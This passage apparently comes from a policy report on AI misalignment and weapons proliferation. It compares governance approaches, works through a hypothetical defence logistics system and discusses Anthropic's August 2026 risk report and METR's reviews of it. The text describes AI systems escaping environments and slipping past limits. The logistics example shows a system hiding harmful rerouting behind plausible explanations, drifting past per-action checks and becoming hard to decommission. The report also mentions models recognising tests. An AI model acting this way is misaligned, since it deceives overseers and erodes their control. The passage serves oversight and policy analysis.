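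Stix and colleagues acknowledge two long-term weaknesses in the playbook. Limits make a system less useful, so competition will push companies and governments to relax them. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant more access, or get around the limits themselves. Stix and colleagues think these pressures will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Safety would then depend on monitoring, control measures and emergency plans working every time.

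Permissions also limit a system only if they are enforced. A misaligned system may ignore an instruction not to post on a website. A software block is harder to get around, but the break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can get out of an environment that people meant to be closed.

The frameworks' biggest gap on proliferation is the escaped agent, which has no institution to set its permissions. Suppliers and the guards of state stocks would still help by protecting the assets themselves, but they would know little about what they were facing. The playbook's decisions about deployment would come too late.

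### The defence logistics system under each approach

The hypothetical defence logistics system shows how much the choice of approach matters. As Bollinger and colleagues describe it, economic and geopolitical pressure leads the ministry to deploy the system quickly, with little adversarial testing, and to give it access to inventory databases, purchasing, transport networks and budgets. The system reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and its plausible explanations hide the problem until forward positions run short in combat.

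An analyst who kept the human models would reasonably look for someone behind the bad decisions, perhaps a corrupt purchasing officer or a foreign intelligence service that had tampered with the software. The analyst would also notice that the vendor had rushed and that the officers had stopped questioning the system. But if everyone involved was loyal and meant well, the investigation would find no threat actor and might close while the rerouting continued.

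If the list of actors included AI, the analyst would profile the system itself and test its plausible explanations. This would be an improvement, because those explanations keep the scenario going. The analyst would also see that decommissioning, the usual consequence, had become hard to impose because the ministry could no longer manage without the system. However, the label "misaligned AI" might lead the ministry to look for a hidden goal when the system was only pursuing the efficiency targets it had been given, and a better target could be enough to fix the problem.

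The task and setting are plainly high-stakes, so under the playbook's approach the ministry would have tested, before the scenario began, how a mistake in one part of the supply chain might spread to the rest. It might have let the system read the inventory and propose purchases, but required an officer to approve them. This approach could miss slow drift within the rules, because a check on individual actions will pass every rerouting that is permitted and looks reasonable.

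Suppose the system may move up to 2% of a forward position's remaining stock each week without approval, and nobody replaces what it moves. After 26 weeks, the position would have this share of its stock left:

0.98²⁶ ≈ 59%

No single move would break the rule, but together the moves would take about two fifths of the position's supplies. A limit on the total, such as a minimum stock that only a commander can waive, would catch this. The ministry could set that limit without a theory of the system's motives.

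The system in the hypothetical orders ordinary supplies, but it would create a proliferation problem if it ordered export-controlled items because they improved its readiness score. A foreign intelligence agency that used the standard model of states would see a defence ministry buying sensitive goods and might conclude that the government wanted a weapon. The government would truthfully deny this, but the agency might not believe it. Analysts who had AI on their list of actors would at least consider another explanation. The playbook's approach would have prevented the system from ordering controlled items, or required a named official to confirm each order.

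If the system began acquiring computing power or money outside the ministry, as in the hybrid cases that Bollinger and colleagues mention, limits inside the ministry would cover less and less of what it did, and a profile of the agent would become more useful.

### Five questions for policymakers

The approaches rest on different assumptions about AI. To bring such assumptions into the open, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask five questions about any proposal:

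1. Does it treat humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems as the relevant actor?
2. What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does it rely on?
3. What kind of risk or opportunity does it focus on?
4. What evidence would support or challenge the existence of that risk or opportunity?
5. Will that evidence probably arrive in time to change course, and can anyone speed it up?

The table applies them to the three approaches.

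| Question | Keep the human models | Add AI as an actor | Start from what needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People, with AI as an aid | AI systems as well as people | Anyone or anything with access |
| Evidence | Past programmes, such as Aum Shinrikyo's | Experiments, recent incidents and comparisons with insiders | Accidents and security practice in other fields |
| Risk | Misuse | Misalignment | Harm through a particular asset or system |
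| Evidence against it | An AI system that seeks a weapon with no human principal | Long experience of capable agents that do not pursue aims of their own | Agents that regularly get past limits, or institutions that keep relaxing them |
| Timing | Possibly too late, because the first case could be a disaster | Early but hard to interpret | Partly before deployment, through testing |

The last row matters most for weapons. A government that keeps the human models until a clear counterexample appears may learn from an attack that it was wrong. Acting too early can also do harm, since badly designed rules can become hard to remove. The Federation of American Scientists recommends policies that remain useful even if the forecast behind them is wrong. Limits on what AI systems can access meet that standard fairly well, because they also reduce ordinary accidents and make stolen accounts less dangerous.

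Adding AI to the list of actors depends more on evidence about particular models, and somebody has to be able to collect it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

The closest thing to a test of such evidence is Anthropic's August 2026 report and the outside reviews of it. Bowman and colleagues had called the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. According to a commentary on the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its automated screening. So even safeguards against misuse by people, the more familiar half of the problem, can fail for a long time before anyone notices.

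To support its misalignment rating, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from milder forms. It says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from undetected pervasive misalignment. If a system pursued a weapon through months of setbacks, its misalignment would probably be closer to the pervasive kind.

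The company also lists ways this case could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often. Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

A simple calculation shows why it matters which of Anthropic's claims carries the most weight:

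Risk = c × m × f

Here c is the chance that a model can cause a catastrophe, m is the chance that it is misaligned in a way that would make it try, and f is the chance that the safeguards fail. With invented values of 1%, 5% and 20%, the risk is one in 10,000. If a more capable model raises c to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk is one in 200. To bring it back to one in 10,000 with the same safeguards, the developer would have to show that m was no higher than 0.1%, which would be hard if models recognise tests.

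In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a company's report can test its reasoning, but they must take much of the underlying evidence on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review also covered misalignment in general. An assessment of whether a model might seek CBRN weapons would need reviewers who understood both the model and the weapons controls and had access to evidence from both halves of a company's framework.

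Reviewers can get better access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, c could rise quickly, before anyone has better evidence about m or f.
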